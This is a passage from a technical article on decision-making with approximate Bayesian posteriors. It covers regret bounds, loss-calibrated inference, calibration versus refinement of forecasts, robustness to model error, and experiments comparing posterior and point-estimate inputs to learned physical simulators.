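‖q − π‖₁ = Σ_z |q(z) − π(z)|.

Let R(a) be the true expected loss of action a, and R_q(a) the expected loss calculated from q. If no state-conditional loss is larger than B in absolute value, R and R_q differ by at most B‖q − π‖₁ for each action. Let a_q be the action that looks best under q and a* the action that really is best. The regret is

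R(a_q) − R(a*) = [R(a_q) − R_q(a_q)] + [R_q(a_q) − R_q(a*)] + [R_q(a*) − R(a*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because a_q minimises R_q. Each of the other two is at most B‖q − π‖₁, so

regret ≤ 2B‖q − π‖₁.

For the owner, the L1 distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and B is 60, which gives a bound of 48. The actual regret is 7. The bound is too loose to be useful to this owner, since even running a machine that is certainly worn has a regret of only 40.

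The bound also connects decisions to training. The excess log loss of a forecaster, compared with one who announces the true posterior, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π. By Pinsker's inequality, ‖q − π‖₁ is at most the square root of twice this divergence, measured with natural logarithms. Averaging over observations gives

average regret ≤ 2B √(2 × excess log loss).

In the example, the divergence is 0.105 and the bound rises to 55. The bound is proportional to the square root of the excess log loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess log loss to a quarter. Guaranteeing an average regret below 1 when B is 60 would require an excess log loss below 0.000035.

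The bound covers every task with losses up to B, including tasks nobody had thought of during training. But it is hard to use in practice because the excess is measured from the log loss of the true posterior, which is usually unknown.

Meng and colleagues get a tighter bound for two actions by looking only at the difference between their expected losses. Running costs 55p − 15 more than repairing when the probability of wear is p. The difference is 7 at the true probability of 0.4, but the owner uses 0.2 and gets −4, an error of 11. The size of the true difference is the *margin*. The owner can choose wrongly only if the error is at least as large as the margin, and the regret is then exactly the margin. The average regret is therefore at most the average size of the error, which makes the bound 11 here instead of 48.

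An estimate of 0.3 would give an error of 5.5, which is less than the margin of 7, so the owner would repair and have no regret. Wang and Zhang's bound would still be 24. The direction of the error also matters. An estimate of 0.6 is as far from 0.4 as 0.2 is, but it leads the owner to repair, which is correct.

The bound is loose partly because B measures the size of the losses instead of the differences between them. Adding 1,000 to every loss would raise the bound from 48 to 848 without changing any decision.

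### Fitting the posterior to the decision

With the exact posterior, one person can calculate the probabilities and another can choose the action later without loss. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) points out that this separation is no longer optimal when the posterior is approximate. Standard methods aim to fit the whole distribution, and may be inaccurate in the region that matters for choosing between actions. If errors are unavoidable, they should be where they don't change the decision.

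Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed fitting the approximation to the decision as well as to the data. Morais and Pillow illustrate the idea with an operator who has noisy measurements of a nuclear reactor's temperature. The posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one above the meltdown point. A bell-curve approximation has only one hump, and standard methods place it over the larger one, so the operator leaves the reactor on even though the small risk of a meltdown justifies shutting it down.

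Such an error can be small. Suppose a meltdown has probability 1% but the approximation gives it 0.1%, and a meltdown costs 10,000 while a shutdown costs 50. Leaving the reactor on has a true expected cost of 100, but the operator calculates 10 and leaves it on, for a regret of 50. This regret is seven times the owner's, even though the divergence is only 0.014, about a seventh of the owner's 0.105.

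Morais and Pillow warn that minimising the divergence may still lead to arbitrarily poor decisions. This is consistent with Wang and Zhang's bound on regret in terms of the same divergence, because the bound grows with the largest loss, which is 10,000 here.

Loss-calibrated inference replaces the posterior, as the target of the approximation, with a *utility-weighted posterior*,

π̃(z) ∝ π(z) U(a, z),

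where U(a, z) is the (positive) expected utility of action a in state z. The reason for this choice is an inequality that holds for any distribution q:

log Σ_z π(z) U(a, z) ≥ Σ_z q(z) log [π(z) U(a, z) / q(z)].

The left side is the logarithm of the action's expected utility. The gap between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and π̃, so bringing q closer to π̃ raises the lower bound on expected utility. The algorithm alternates between improving q for the current action and choosing the best action for the current q.

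The alternation can get stuck. If leaving the reactor on has zero utility in a meltdown, the weighted posterior for that action excludes the meltdown states, so leaving it on continues to look best. In Morais and Pillow's example, the loss-calibrated version of variational inference, a standard approximation method, leads to the decision to leave the reactor on. Their own method approximates each data point's contribution separately and adds a term for the utility. It leads to the decision to shut the reactor down, although its curve fits the true posterior poorly. In their tests on classification problems, the gains from loss calibration were modest.

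Training a forecaster on decision loss alone does not ensure accurate probabilities. Suppose a repair costs 20 and the true chance of wear is 40%. A forecaster who announces 100% still leads the owner to the right action, which is to repair, and so has the lowest possible decision loss. But if the price rose to 30, an owner relying on that forecast would still repair, although running the machine would cost only 27 on average. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) addresses such degenerate solutions by combining the decision loss with a score for the whole forecast distribution.

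### Calibrated forecasts that leave out information

A natural check on approximate probabilities is calibration, or whether they match long-run frequencies. But a calibrated forecast can be uninformative, like the owner's constant "20%", or it can be partly informative and still omit information the decision requires.

In the heat example, the three readings give breakdown probabilities of 8.2%, 31.8% and 32.5%. A forecaster who can't distinguish x1 from x2 could announce 17.1% after either. This forecast is calibrated, since 17.1% of machines left running on those mornings would break down. But an owner who relies on it runs the machine after both readings and again pays 18 per morning instead of 15.

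Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, uses the term *grouping loss* for the gap between the observable information and the information the calibrated forecast uses. For a decision between two actions, Meng and colleagues give the exact increase in expected loss that results from this gap. Choosing correctly after x1 saves 11.76 on 42.5% of mornings, or 5 per morning on average, and choosing correctly after x2 saves the same amount on 25.5% of mornings, or 3 on average. Someone who merges the two readings can keep only the larger saving, so their expected loss rises by 3 per morning.

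DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, define an order among calibrated forecasters, for whom events given probability p occur a fraction p of the time. Forecaster A is at least as *refined* as forecaster B if randomising A's forecasts can produce calibrated forecasts with the same frequencies as B's. The least refined forecaster always announces the overall frequency, and the most refined always announces 0 or 1 and is always right. They prove that, among calibrated forecasters, this order is the same as Blackwell's order on experiments, so a more refined forecaster is at least as useful for any decision whose payoff depends on the forecast event.

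Their score decomposition separates the two qualities, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends it to more than two outcomes:

average score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability penalty.

For breakdowns, the score can be the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a breakdown occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Uncertainty is the average score of someone who always announces the overall frequency, 22%. Resolution measures how widely the true breakdown frequencies for the different announced probabilities spread around 22%. The reliability penalty measures how far the announced probabilities are from those frequencies.

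| Announcements after x1, x2 and x3 | Resolution | Reliability penalty | Average score (lower is better) | Cost at face value | Cost after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2%, 31.8%, 32.5% | 0.014 | 0 | 0.158 | 15 | 15 |
| 17.1%, 17.1%, 32.5% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.166 | 18 | 18 |
| 22%, 22%, 22% | 0 | 0 | 0.172 | 20 | 20 |
| 4.1%, 15.9%, 16.2% | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.173 | 22 | 15 |

The last forecaster always announces half the true probability. This gives the worst score in the table, and an owner who believed the announcements would never repair. But an owner who compared past announcements with breakdowns would learn to double the announced probability, and would then do as well as an owner with the best forecast. No such correction can help the second or third forecaster. Bröcker notes that a score alone cannot generally rank unreliable forecasts by how much information they contain.

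Good calibration is weak evidence that an approximate posterior is adequate. Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, and they recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead.

### When the model or the task may change

If the model is wrong, even an exact calculation gives only an approximate posterior. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that worn machines show x2 half of the time, not 7.5% of the time. The correct posterior after x2 is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.24), or 29%, which is above the repair threshold. The owner can make this correction if they wrote down "x2", but not if they wrote down only the original posterior, 1/17, because they then can't tell whether the reading was x1 or x2.

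A change in the prior is easier to handle. The owner can multiply the stored posterior odds by the new prior odds and divide by the old ones. The owner needs the observation again only if the likelihoods change.

Many modern methods train a network once to produce a posterior for any observation. According to *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), they typically assume that the simulator behind the training data is correct. One alternative is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power β below 1. After x3, setting β = 1/2 reduces the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 and the probability of wear from 1/2 to 1/3. The owner should still repair unless β falls below about 0.29, so the decision is fairly robust to overconfidence in the gauge. But x1 and x2 have the same likelihood ratio, so they give the same posterior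 at every β, and this method would not have revealed the manufacturer's discovery.

A summary designed for one loss can also fail when the loss changes. Meng and colleagues show that when the loss is the squared distance from any target in a plane, three numbers are enough to choose between two actions: the differences in the actions' mean positions and in their mean squared distances from a fixed point. In a counterexample, the first action always misses the target by 1 after one history. After another history, it hits with probability 2/3 and misses by √3 otherwise. The average squared miss is 1 after both histories, and the three numbers are the same. If the loss becomes the fourth power of the miss, the first action's average loss is 1 after the first history and 3 after the second. The second action's average loss is 2 after either history, so the first action is better after the first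 history but worse after the second.

Keeping eight numbers instead of three solves the problem for fourth powers. The posterior over the full hidden state works for both losses, but a later task that depends on something outside that state would still require the observation.

### Posteriors in physical simulators

Wang and Zhang's single-snapshot simulators provide the most detailed test of a posterior against a point estimate. One network estimates probabilities for the hidden states in the catalogue. A second network receives the snapshot and a summary of these probabilities, and predicts how the system develops.

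The first experiment used synthetic data for which the exact posterior could be calculated. The 64 hidden states were divided into groups, and states in the same group produced the same kind of snapshot but different futures. The larger the group, the less certain the most likely state was. In the table, the observed gap is the difference in Brier error between a network that selected one state and a network that kept the posterior. The task loss covers both predictions of the future and answers to questions about the hidden state.

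| States in the group | Probability of the most likely state | Predicted minimum error of a point estimate | Observed gap | Task loss, point | Task loss, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 0.884 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.289 | 0.271 |
| 8 | 0.835 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.349 | 0.319 |
| 16 | 0.790 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.401 | 0.352 |

The observed gap closely follows the predicted one. It can be slightly smaller because the posterior network also makes errors. The gap almost disappeared when the networks received four consecutive snapshots, which were usually enough to identify the hidden state.

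Most of the improvement on the tasks came from inferring the hidden state at all. Wang and Zhang measured how much of the gap each method closed between a direct simulator, which ignored the hidden state, and a simulator that received the true state. The point estimate closed 54% of the gap and the posterior 62%. A larger direct simulator closed 40%, and a direct simulator that also learned to predict the hidden labels closed 50%. Extra capacity and extra labels explain only part of the improvement over the direct simulator.

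The second set of tests used PDEBench, a public collection of simulated fluids and chemical processes. The researchers hid information such as viscosity or the boundary type and asked for predictions 100 steps ahead. The average relative error was 0.175 for the direct simulator, 0.132 with the inferred posterior and 0.103 with the true hidden information, so the posterior closed 59% of the gap. A direct simulator that predicted its own uncertainty but did not infer a hidden state had an error of 0.152. The posterior helped in all four families of simulations and with all four network designs. It closed 39% of the gap on the least ambiguous quarter of snapshots and 74% on the most ambiguous.

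These comparisons change several parts of the simulator at once. A test with a different type of simulator better isolates the effect of replacing the posterior with a point, because both versions used the same trained networks. The point version passed the most likely state to the simulator, while the posterior version sampled states from the posterior and combined the results. The last column gives the Brier error on a separate question about the boundary in the shallow-water simulations.

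| What the simulator received besides the snapshot | Prediction error | Error on the boundary question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.174 | not tested |
| Nothing, but trained to predict the hidden labels too | 0.172 | 0.132 |
| The most likely state | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Samples from the posterior | 0.132 | 0.117 |
| The true state | 0.103 | 0 |

Using the most likely state closed about a third of the gap in prediction error, while using posterior samples closed 59%. On the boundary question, using the most likely state did worse than a network that learned the labels as an extra task. The most-likely-state and posterior-sample versions had the same labels and trained simulator, so this is good evidence that discarding the uncertainty was harmful.

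The earlier test, in which ignoring an irrelevant factor saved simulations, isolated the effect of the choice of latent state. The factor's eight values turned 64 hidden states into 512. With 40,000 simulations, a network that inferred all 512 and then summed over the irrelevant factor had a squared posterior error of 0.0294, compared with 0.0187 for a network that inferred only the 64 relevant states. The two should agree with unlimited data, so the difference comes from learning unnecessary detail from limited data. A network that learned only one of the three features making up the hidden state did much worse, with an error of 0.0765. The type of estimator mattered little, since two quite different modern methods performed almost equally well in a separate fluid test.

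The researchers also tried harder conditions, in which the hidden buoyancy could take any value in a range. They compared simulations from the posterior mean with simulations from 64 posterior samples, using a score that rewards accurate distributions of futures. The samples improved the score from 0.149 to 0.144 on clean snapshots and from 0.204 to 0.174 on noisy, incomplete ones. When the buoyancy was also outside the training range, the score improved from 0.248 to 0.206, although the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true value only 84% of the time. Some of the samples' advantage comes from the choice of score, because a single prediction cannot represent uncertainty.

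Learning the posterior required labels for the hidden states. When only 10% of the PDEBench training examples had them, the posterior method closed 31% of the gap, down from 59%. A group of five direct simulators closed 42% without any hidden-state labels, though it took about five times as much computation as one simulator. These results favor the posterior method when labels are plentiful, but not when they are scarce.

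Wang and Zhang also relied on a catalogue of states fixed in advance. Because their simulator always received the snapshot as well as the posterior, they did not test whether the posterior could replace the observation.

They also did not test closed-loop control, in which a controller acts on a prediction, observes the result and acts again. In that setting, an error in the posterior could affect the next action, and through it the next snapshot, so the gains in prediction may not carry over to control.
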